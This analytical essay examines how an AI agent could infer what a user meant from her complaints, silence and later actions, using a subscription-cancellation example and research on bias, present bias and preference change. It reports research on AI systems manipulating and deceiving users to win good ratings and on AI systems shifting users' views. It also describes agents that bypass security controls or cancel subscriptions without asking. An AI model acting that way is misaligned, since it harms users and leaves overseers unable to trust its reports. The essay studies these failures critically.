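In one of Fischhoff's experiments, students read a short passage about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Others read the same passage with an added sentence saying the British had won, and they said the passage made a British victory 57% likely. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like this across four events. In every one, people who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

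Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the average difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess how uninformed students had answered, it was 8.7 points. In a related study, people predicted the results of Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When they believed an event had occurred, they later remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

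Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a replication database, lists three. One, from 2021, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people showed both the bias and real learning. After learning some facts, they misremembered their earlier estimates as more accurate than they were, but also made better estimates about new objects.

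These experiments tested beliefs about facts, so applying them to what a person wanted is an extrapolation. If the effect is similar, the user could sincerely say that she had always meant to go back to the course, or that any sensible agent would have foreseen the problem, because what she knew in April shaped her view of January. Her answers to the questions in the first table about what she would have done in January are therefore weaker evidence than anything she wrote in January.

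Outcomes also affect whether people think a decision was good. In the first experiment in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician performed a heart operation known to kill 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information both times. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. The bias was somewhat larger when a physician decided for the patient than when the patient decided, which may be relevant to agents, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

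Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They found a large effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on who made the decision. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations even among people who said outcomes should not count. Outcome bias therefore has firmer support than hindsight bias does from the replications that FORRT lists.

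People also judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man takes a sure 200 dollars over an 80% chance of 300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. The user with the language course can easily see that she would otherwise still have the course at 12 dollars a month. If the course had gone out of business a week after the agent cancelled it, she might have praised the agent for the same decision.

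An objection made before the agent acts avoids these problems, because there is no outcome yet. Many of the interruptions in SWE-chat came at this point. In about 15% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, though that step made up only 0.1% of its tool calls overall. An agent that announced each cancellation a week ahead would get the same kind of evidence from its user.

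### What approval and silence are worth

Outcome bias affects approval as much as complaint. If the agent cancels ten subscriptions and the user is pleased, she may be reacting to the money she saved more than to how the agent decided. Her reaction is more informative when it goes against the outcome. If she objects to a cancellation that saved her money, she probably has a reason other than the result, and if she approves of one that cost her money, she probably accepts the rule behind it.

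People may also approve of things they didn't choose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even when later suspicions were counted. Most of the others explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

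The researchers call this choice blindness. The same group later found it among supermarket shoppers who tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked a favorite, and then tried what they thought was that favorite again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches.

These were quick choices with little at stake, and someone would surely notice the loss of a course she used every day. She might be less likely to notice the loss of a subscription she had forgotten. If the agent told her, "I cancelled the magazine, as you wanted," and she replied that she never read it anyway, she might be making up a reason for a decision that was not hers. Her reply would be good evidence that she can do without the magazine, but weak evidence that she had wanted to cancel it. The agent would learn more by asking an open question before revealing what it had done.

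Silence is even weaker evidence, because she may not have noticed anything. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to recall a time when one had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific, relevant failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 types in the researchers' classification. When the researchers described all 23 in short scenarios, at least one person said they had experienced each type. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it said they had experienced it.

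The participants also thought that the most serious failures, including bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking, would be the hardest to notice. Their ratings are opinions and don't measure what people notice, but if they are right, a user's silence is least reassuring where an agent could do the most harm.

How strongly a user's silence suggests approval depends on how likely she was to notice the action and complain if she minded. Suppose an agent cancels 100 subscriptions, and the user would object to 20 of the cancellations if she knew about them. If she notices only 5 of those 20 and complains about all 5, she says nothing about the other 95 cancellations, but would object to 15 of them, or about 16%. Her silence about a cancellation therefore lowers the chance that she would object to it only from 20% to about 16%. If she had read a message about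 every cancellation and always complained when she minded, her silence would have lowered that chance to zero.

Keeping an agent's work, like staying silent about it, may not mean the user approved of it. In SWE-chat, developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, and 56% in sessions where they shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the first group may have had better code or may have checked it less.

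The agent in the subscription case cancelled the course without telling its user. If it had made earlier cancellations the same way, it could not reasonably treat her silence about them as approval.

### Words and costly acts

Complaining takes the user almost no effort, and she may exaggerate if she hopes for a refund. But she can include a reason, and she usually benefits from giving the agent the real one because it will act for her again. An action that requires her to give something up is harder to dismiss, though it may be weaker evidence than it seems.

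If she rejoins the course at 18 dollars a month, she shows that it is worth at least that much to her. If she doesn't rejoin, that suggests only that it is worth less than 18 dollars to her. She had been paying 12, so the agent may still have been wrong to cancel.

| What the course is worth to her each month | At 12 dollars, before the cancellation | At 18 dollars, after it | Effect of the cancellation |
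|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 12 dollars | She would rather cancel | She stays out | She is better off |
| Between 12 and 18 dollars | She would rather keep it | She stays out | She loses the difference between its worth and 12 dollars |
| More than 18 dollars | She would rather keep it | She rejoins | She pays 6 dollars more |

If the course is worth 15 dollars a month to her, she was gaining 3 dollars a month from it and now gains nothing. She has a real grievance, but she won't rejoin, because she would be paying 18 dollars for something worth 15. An agent that took complaints seriously only when users paid to undo its actions would ignore her complaint.

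Rejoining also takes time and effort, so doing it is slightly stronger evidence that she values the course, and staying out is even weaker evidence that she doesn't. If the agent's maker refunds the difference, rejoining no longer shows that the course is worth 18 dollars to her. Rejoining in April shows what the course is worth to her then, which may be more than in January.

Different reactions are also evidence about different things. Rejoining is evidence about whether she wanted the course, while adding an exception to the January sentence is evidence about what she wants the rule to cover. If she takes away the agent's permission to cancel anything, she may no longer trust it, whatever she thinks of the course.

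People may play down a problem that their actions reveal. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' survey described throwing away all of an agent's changes and redoing the fix by hand, yet rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Another did not use an agent's overcomplicated work, but rated the failure "not at all serious" and was extremely likely to delegate again. An agent that relied on these ratings would underestimate the trouble it had caused, and would be wrong to treat the participants' willingness to delegate again as approval of what it had done.

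The agent could learn more if its actions were easy to undo. For example, it could schedule the cancellation for the end of the month, tell her, and let her reverse it with one click while the old rate still applies. If she reverses it, the course is probably worth at least 12 dollars a month to her. If she reads the message and lets the course lapse, it is probably worth less than that. The agent could not have concluded this from her refusal to rejoin at 18 dollars.

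## When the person has changed between instruction and reaction

Suppose the user complains about the language course because of a lasting change in her, not a momentary reaction such as surprise at the price. In January she understood her instruction and wanted to get rid of courses she wasn't using. In March she decided to move abroad. In April she sincerely wants the course, though she has learned nothing new about its terms since January.

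This case is fairly easy. She can revise her own instructions, so the agent should follow her April view in whatever it does next. The agent still had authority when it acted, because she hadn't told it about the move. Her April view is also the better guide to whether losing the course was bad for her, since she would be using the course from April on.

Inferring what a user wanted gets harder if she foresaw her later view and gave the instruction to override it, if she has since lost some abilities, or if the agent helped change her mind.

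An agent also has to tell a lasting change from a passing one. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 histories of users' interest in particular categories of content. Interest kept returning in 77% of them, faded in 13%, and was a short burst in 1%. But people can keep clicking on things they would like to give up, so these figures are better evidence of what users pay attention to than of what they want. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier or later moral judgment depends on why they differ.

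### A purchase at 11 p.m.

At noon a user tells her agent to block any purchase she tries to make late at night. At 11 p.m. she finds a jacket and tells the agent to buy it. The jacket would give her 10 units of pleasure immediately but take away 15 next month, and she counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value.

- At noon, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so the purchase is worth (10 − 15) / 2 = −2.5.
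- At 11 p.m., only the cost is in the future, so the purchase is worth 10 − 15/2 = +2.5.

Economists call this pattern present bias. In the usual model, a person at time *t* values a stream of benefits *u* at *u*ₜ + *β*(*δu*ₜ₊₁ + *δ*²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …), where *δ* is ordinary patience and *β* is the extra discount on everything that isn't immediate. Here we set *δ* at 1 and *β* at one half. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which people plan to wait for the later of two rewards while both are distant, then take the earlier one as it comes close.

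The agent can help separate present bias from a change of mind by asking her at 11 p.m. whether she would place a binding order for the jacket to arrive next week. If she is only present-biased, she will say no, because the pleasure is no longer immediate and the order is worth −2.5. If she has come to value the jacket at 20, the order is worth (20 − 15) / 2 = +2.5, and she will say yes.

Economists have several ways to judge what is better for someone like this. The long-run view removes the extra discount and keeps only ordinary patience, so the jacket is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and the block is right. This treats giving in to immediate temptation as an error, which not everyone accepts. Bernheim and Rangel point out that some people trust choices made at a distance because they avoid lapses of self-control, while others think people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Following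 the preference she holds most often doesn't settle the question either, because she spends most of her life at a distance from this purchase but may make most of her purchases on the spot.

A second approach treats her at each moment as a separate self and ranks one option above another only if all the selves agree. Her noon self prefers the block and her 11 p.m. self prefers the jacket, so this approach ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel's P* gives the same result here.

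### Why the first moment can govern

P* ranks even fewer pairs of options when it counts staged choices, in which a person settles a plan bit by bit. Suppose she can have one of three treats, worth 4 at noon, 7 at 11 p.m. or 12 next month, and she halves the value of anything she has to wait for. If she could commit herself at noon, she would pick the last treat, which is worth 6 to her then. If she can't commit, she expects to take the second treat at 11 p.m., when it will be worth 7 and the last still only 6. At noon the second treat is worth only 3.5, so she takes the first, which is worth 4. She has chosen the smallest treat when the largest was available, so P* no longer ranks the largest above the smallest.

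Bernheim and Rangel therefore explore leaving staged choices out, reasoning that a plan made all at once expresses a single coherent point of view. Leaving them out doesn't affect the choice about the jacket alone, since she could make that choice in one step at either time. But suppose setting up the block takes a little effort at noon, which she values at −0.1. At noon she prefers the block, at −0.1, to the jacket, at −2.5. At 11 p.m. she can't choose between those two outcomes, because by then she has either made the effort or she hasn't. Noon is the only time she can choose between them, so P* ranks the block higher.

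| Criterion | Free block or jacket | Block costing 0.1 at noon, or jacket |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run view | Block (0 against −5) | Block (−0.1 against −5) |
| Agreement among all selves | No ranking | No ranking |
| P*, without staged choices | No ranking | Block |

Oddly, P* ranks the costly block above the jacket but does not rank the free block above it. Still, if she has all three options at noon, the jacket is no longer among the best, because the costly block beats it. Most budgets offer some small trade-off between now and later. Bernheim and Rangel prove that where those trade-offs are continuous, the best plans are exactly the ones she would rank highest at the first moment.

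This result depends on our not knowing how the later selves feel about the past. Economists who use the test of agreement usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future, but no choice could confirm this, because nobody can choose what has already happened. Her 11 p.m. self might care a good deal about having made an effort at noon, in which case she too might prefer the block. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion is equivalent to requiring that an option remain among the best whatever the later selves feel about the past. The jacket fails that requirement. The first self has no past in the model, so this uncertainty doesn't apply to her.

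Her noon choice therefore takes priority because we know less about the other moments, not because she judges better at noon. The result also depends on when the analyst's record begins. If it begins at 11 p.m., she favors the jacket at the first moment. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that once a later moment arrives, the original plan is still among the best remaining plans, but others may be too. An agent that gets her message at 11 p.m. can't use the theorem to conclude that the jacket would be worse for her.

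### The debate over advance directives

Philosophers and lawyers have argued most carefully about earlier and later selves in cases of dementia. An advance directive is a set of instructions a patient leaves for when she can no longer make medical decisions. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells the best-known case. A medical student met Margo, a woman with advanced dementia, and described her as one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo had once signed a directive refusing all but palliative care if she developed dementia, because she thought life with dementia was not worth living.

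Dworkin argues that the directive Margo signed earlier should stand, however much she now seems to enjoy her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out his premises. Respect for a person's autonomy comes before concern for her welfare, and autonomy is the ability to act from genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. Someone who has lost that ability altogether can no longer form interests with authority over her care, and her fundamental interests are still the ones her earlier self defined.

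The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replies that Dworkin conflates two abilities, holding values and acting on them. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may care deeply about her family but be too confused to act on that. Jaworska argues that the patient's ability to value things is enough to give her present interests authority, and that the person deciding for her should help her act on them.

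The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser also defends the present patient, even one who has kept no values. The simplest argument on this side is that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. Whoever makes it should do their best for the patient as she is now, and interests she no longer has seem irrelevant to that. One answer is that Margo has a single life, which can go better or worse as a whole. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* disputes this, arguing that a directive loses authority if only weak psychological connections link the patient to the person who signed it. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* challenges Dworkin's appeal to autonomy, arguing that respecting a person's autonomy means honoring only her current desires.

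None of this gives an agent much reason to prefer the noon self to the 11 p.m. self. The debate concerns patients who can't decide for themselves. When patients can decide, doctors defer to what they say now, and even Dworkin requires a general loss of autonomy, not just trouble with one complicated decision. A tired woman looking at jackets is far from such a loss. Jaworska's argument does apply to everyday cases, though, because a user who can't find the right setting or follow the terms of a contract still has wishes that the agent should help her carry out.

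*Advance medical decision-making differs across first- and third-person perspectives* (Toomey, Lewis and colleagues) found that people's judgments about whether to follow an earlier or a later preference depended on whether they were deciding for themselves or for someone else. An auditor may therefore disagree with the user about which of the user's preferences to follow.

### Instructions meant to bind

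The user's foresight is a better reason to follow her noon instruction than any superiority of her noon self, because she saw the later request coming. In a self-binding instruction, the user expects to want something else later and tells the agent to refuse it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, gives an example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget what she said and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether the assistant should respect her original preference or the autonomy of "current Alice".

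The user gave the noon instruction because she expected to make requests like the one for the jacket, so the agent can learn very little from that request about what she meant at noon. But when she gave the January instruction about subscriptions, she didn't predict that she would object, so the agent may learn something new about what she meant from her complaint.

Her prediction also limits how far the agent should apply the instruction. If she needs a train ticket at 11 p.m. because her mother has fallen ill, her words cover the purchase, but it isn't the kind she was guarding against. She also didn't promise to keep the rule forever. If she tells the agent to drop the rule a week later, at noon and with nothing in her basket, she has probably changed her mind rather than given in to present bias, because she is as far from temptation as she was when she set the rule.

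### "I'll be glad I did it"

An agent might defend going against what its user wants now by predicting that she will thank it later. People often reason this way about themselves. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) starts with a harmless case, in which Harman works on a paper instead of going to a movie because she knows she will be glad tomorrow that she did.

She then describes cases where the same argument fails. A drug might make someone unreasonably happy with terrible choices, or an explorer might come home delighted because misleading evidence had convinced her that she had made a discovery. The argument can also fail when the later gladness is reasonable. A fourteen-year-old who has a child now will love that child and be glad she had it. If she waits, she will be glad of that too. The argument then supports both choices, so it can't be a good reason for either.

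Harman suggests that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will be no worse placed then to know or evaluate things, she should prefer it now. The principle looks plausible because her later self seems like an expert whose opinion she already has. But Harman rejects the argument that she should join the Army Reserves because she'll be glad she did. Service would teach her to value toughness and respect for authority, which she doesn't especially value now.

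The user could easily be glad whether the agent cancels the language course or keeps it. She may take up pottery in the free evenings and be glad a year later that the course was cancelled, but she may also be glad if the agent keeps it and she goes back to the lessons. Even if the agent correctly predicts that she will approve of the cancellation, that doesn't give it a reason to cancel unless it has also considered how she would feel about keeping the course.

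### When the agent helps to cause the change

Predicted approval is an even worse guide if the agent can cause that approval. Carroll and colleagues model a series of decisions in which the way a person scores outcomes can change, including through the AI system's actions. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would currently score each step of this at −100, but once converted he would score it at +100. The table compares three such steps with doing nothing, which we score at 0.

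| Whose view scores the steps | Showing conspiracies | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's view at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's view at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Bob's view at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |

Scoring the system by the user's final view rewards it for changing the user's mind, even when there is only one step, because the score ignores the original objection. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. The system can do this without lying, and the user's approval can be sincere. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well, and she might end up truly satisfied.

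Using Bob's initial view protects him if he starts out skeptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it rewards the system for keeping him one. One could instead use the views a person would have come to hold without the system, but that gives up the system's help in improving those views, which is what people want from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence seems welcome, so the scores alone can't distinguish teaching from manipulation.

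Current training methods are open to the same problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles scoring by the final view, because people judge a response after reading it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but the experiment shows that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people.

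Sometimes a person's later judgment is the better one to trust. *RLHS* (2025) proposes having people rate a chatbot's advice after they see a simulated outcome of following it, instead of immediately. This reduces the chatbot's incentive to make bad advice sound good, because the later rating is based on more facts. But if the advice had changed what the person cares about, she couldn't learn from the outcome whether that change was welcome.

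One could ask her about the change itself. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preferences about what one's preferences should be from preferences about how they form. Someone might be happy to lose interest in languages because she discovered pottery, but object if she lost it because her agent had influenced her without her noticing. Asking her is a sensible test, but the agent's influence may also have shaped her answer. Kanwal and Tran conclude that nobody can say which changes are improvements without further moral commitments, and that more should be required of a system the more influence it has.

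In the subscription case, suppose the agent had sent the user a cheerful note every month after the cancellation, saying how much she had saved and never mentioning the old rate. If she approved of the cancellation by July, her approval would partly reflect the notes. It would be much better evidence of what she wanted if she had reached that view without them.

### Regret in real conversations

Most research on influence uses models and simulations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for influence in about 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. (Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.) They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

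To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model filtered out those with little relevance, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe for their potential to disempower the user. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level.

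| What the models found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had adopted inauthentic value judgments | None detected |

The third row represents roughly 270 conversations. Typically, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. Most of the users whose beliefs had become distorted expressed no regret. Some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of their new beliefs, and most continued to hold them.

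These rates are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation by itself and could find regret only if the user came back to the same conversation to express it. The rates also come from chats on all sorts of topics, so they don't measure how often people regret what an agent does on a standing instruction. The models rated the potential for disempowerment as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

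Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to hold distorted beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different response, so this doesn't prove that people prefer to be misled. But it fits the worry about scoring by later approval, since people who never noticed the problem gave good ratings.

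The researchers then tested whether a model Anthropic had trained to predict human preferences would favor disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers didn't change much. The preference model didn't favor them as strongly as the thumbs ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably select against them either.

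## Inferring intent with a probabilistic model of the person

The user may have changed her wishes in March, or she may have wanted to keep courses like this one since January. Neither the agent nor an auditor can observe which is true, but they can judge how well each explanation fits the evidence and give it a probability. To do that, they need a model of how her wants and beliefs lead to what she says and does. Bernheim and Rangel's P* doesn't require such a model because it compares her choices without specifying how she made them.

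### Working with a model or without one

*Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) argues that a policy maker who sees people of limited rationality choose inconsistently should judge their welfare with a model of how they choose. One reason to use a model is that people overlook options. Suppose the agent's help page listed the pause function in January but the user never read it, and the agent never offered her a pause in February. P* would then rank cancelling above pausing, because she never chose to pause when she could have cancelled. In a model where she chooses only among the options she has noticed, her January choice would be no evidence about pausing.

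Bernheim would set that choice aside before applying P*, as he would for people who stop reading partway down a list. Doing so requires no further theory of how she thinks. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* illustrates this with two investments. One pays out 10 dollars plus interest at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays 24 dollars after 15 days. They are worth the same to within a few cents, so if Norman would pay more for one than the other, the wording is affecting him. If he also fails a test on compound interest, the observer has grounds to ignore what he would pay for the 10-dollar investment, and doesn't need to model his patience or attitude to risk.

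Bernheim also doubts that economists know enough about people to build reliable models. He imagines a family of economists who agree that people consider every option that scores above a threshold on scale *u*, then choose the one that scores highest on scale *s*. Norman thinks *u* measures how much people like an option and *s* measures how noticeable it is. Norma thinks it is the other way round. Their daughter Felicity thinks both scales are preferences, which people struggle to reconcile. All three predict the same choices, but they disagree about which choices leave people better off.

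Bernheim's method seems safer when it gives an answer, but setting choices aside can leave an observer with no evidence. If the user overlooked the pause every time, P* can't rank it once those choices are gone, and the agent still has to deal with the subscriptions. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, reports that economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces that lead them to unwise decisions, such as false beliefs. The agent can hardly avoid doing something similar, because it can't treat the April complaint as evidence without assuming something about why people complain.

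### From behavior back to preferences

An observer can use Bayes' rule to revise the probability of an explanation in light of evidence. The observer starts with the prior, the probability of the explanation before seeing the evidence, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. The observer does this for every explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

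The likelihood has to allow for mistakes, because otherwise a single mistake could rule out what the person actually wanted. A common approach makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(*α* × *U*), where *U* is how much the action is worth to the person and *α* is how reliably she picks the better action. If one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other, she picks it half the time when *α* is 0, 73% of the time when *α* is 1, and 95% of the time when *α* is 3.

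Some models of a person treat mistakes as random, but many mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model with only random error would predict the smoking well and infer that the smoker wants to smoke. Evans and colleagues therefore built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and present bias together.

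In one of their examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up in the donut shop. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to a closer branch. The model's explanation is that she slightly prefers the cafe but did not foresee how tempting the donuts would be up close. Beth has similar preferences but knows her weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If Beth's route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, the model allows for the possibility that she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

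In a third example, a person chooses between the cafe and the donut chain on three occasions and picks donuts twice. A model without present bias infers that she prefers donuts. The fuller model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because on the second occasion she goes out of her way to avoid the donuts. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% (with a margin of error of 7 points) thought she preferred the cafe. That is close to an even split, so it supports only the conclusion that people don't simply count choices.

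In a model like this, if the user skipped her lessons every evening because she was tired and television was easier, she may be like Alice, and her 63 days without a login are weak evidence that she doesn't value the course. But the missing logins alone don't show why she skipped the lessons. Evidence like Beth's detour, such as a reminder the user had set for herself to practice, would help.

### An instruction as evidence about the cases its author had in mind

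Writing an instruction is a kind of behavior too, and the author can get it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to reward functions, which are numerical scores that a designer tells a robot to maximize. In the paper's example, the designer, also called Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She pictures a world of dirt paths and lawns, and forgets that the robot might meet lava. A robot that takes her score literally may drive into it.

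The researchers assume instead that a designer is likely to write a given score to the extent that it would produce good results, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. As a formula,

*P*(written score | true score, environment) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*),

where *V* is how well the robot would do by her true score if it followed the written one in that environment, and *β* is how good she is at writing scores. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written score to the true one. On maps without lava, a designer who dreads lava and one who doesn't mind it would write the same score. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should stay as unsure about it as it was before.

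In simulations, the designer had in mind maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that considered a range of possible true scores and planned for the worst one entered lava less often than those that followed the written score, even without a sensor that identified lava. Both kinds did worse when the designer's score relied on a classifier that labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target. The robots that followed the written score went wrong when the classifier mistook lava for the target. Those that planned for the worst had a harder inference to make, because the score applied to the classifier's labels rather than directly to the sensor readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst also has a drawback, because the robot will avoid anything its designer failed to foresee, even a pot of gold.

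They compare their method to the way people interpret ordinary speech. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, since the speaker would otherwise have said "all". Similarly, the user didn't include an exception in the January sentence, which suggests that she didn't want one, but only if she had the relevant case in mind.

Suppose that, before reading the sentence, we think she is equally likely to want or not want to exempt a course with an old rate. Suppose also that she would certainly have written the exception if she had wanted it and had thought of such a course.

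- If she definitely had such a course in mind, the sentence rules out the exception.
- If she definitely didn't, the sentence tells us nothing, and the probability that she wanted one stays at 0.5.
- If there was one chance in three that she had it in mind, the probability falls to 0.4, because she would have written the bare sentence two times in three if she wanted the exception and every time if she didn't.

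The record contains some clues about what she had in mind when she wrote the rule. She had just read her card bill, which may well have listed the course. But counting back 63 days from April puts her last login between late January and late February, so she was probably still using the course at the time, or had only just stopped. She would have had little reason to think of it as a forgotten subscription. The bill would also have shown the 12 dollars she was paying, but not the 18 dollars she would have to pay to rejoin.

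*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, a 2018 follow-up, suggests a way to handle more than one instruction. A designer writes a separate score for each environment, and the method treats each score as a separate observation and combines them. An agent could combine the January rule with the February choice in the same way. The rule is evidence about forgotten subscriptions on a bill, and the choice is evidence about one unused subscription when a pause was available. Neither is much evidence about what she wants when cancelling would mean losing an old rate.

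People can also write a poor instruction because they are wrong about what the agent will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a user who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. It pays at once from the checking account, and the user incurs overdraft fees. The outcome the user expected included their true goals, so knowing their expectations would have helped the chatbot infer those goals. In the subscription case, the agent's February message may have led the user to think it would always offer her options before cancelling anything. If so, she may have left the rule alone because she thought it already required the agent to ask her first.

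Sikes and Sreedharan gave language models planning problems in which the human had goals that the agent had not been told about. The models saw the plan the human expected and had to name all the goals. Results varied widely by type of problem. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest model, found 75% of the hidden goals in problems about planetary rovers and 55% in problems about satellites. It identified the full set of hidden goals, without adding false ones, in 56% of the rover problems and 15% of the satellite problems.

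None of the models asked a question unless the researchers told it to, which is less surprising given that the prompt asked directly for an answer. Performance improved substantially on some types of problem when the researchers had the models ask questions first. But another language model with perfect information about the goals answered those questions, and the user with the language course may be less sure what her goals were.

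### The subscription case in numbers

The following calculation uses invented numbers. Of the possible causes of the April complaint, it considers three:

- **Exception:** in January she would already have exempted the course if she had thought of it.
- **Change:** in January she would have let the course go, but her wishes have changed since.
- **Price:** she is reacting to the loss of the old rate, and would write the same rule today.

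The agent gives these explanations prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. It then learns that she complained and, later, that she left the January rule unchanged.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance that she complains | Posterior after the complaint | Chance that she then leaves the rule unchanged | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Change | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
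| Price | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.52 |

For the complaint, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.36, 0.18 and 0.12, which add up to 0.66. The posterior for an exception is therefore 0.36 / 0.66, or about 0.55. Multiplying again by the chance that she leaves the rule unchanged gives 0.072, 0.018 and 0.096, and rescaling those gives the last column. (Its figures add up to 1.01 because of rounding.)

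The complaint makes an exception the most likely explanation, but it doesn't help the agent tell an exception from a change of wishes. She would complain 90% of the time in either case, so an exception is twice as likely as a change both before and after the complaint. An agent that concluded she had meant an exception all along would be favoring that explanation over a change because of its prior, not because of the complaint.

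The fact that she left the rule unchanged helps slightly to tell them apart, but evidence with a date would help much more. Suppose the agent finds that in March she booked a flight to a country where people speak the language. If the chance of such a booking is 50% when her wishes have changed and 5% otherwise, the probability of a change rises from 0.10 to 0.52.

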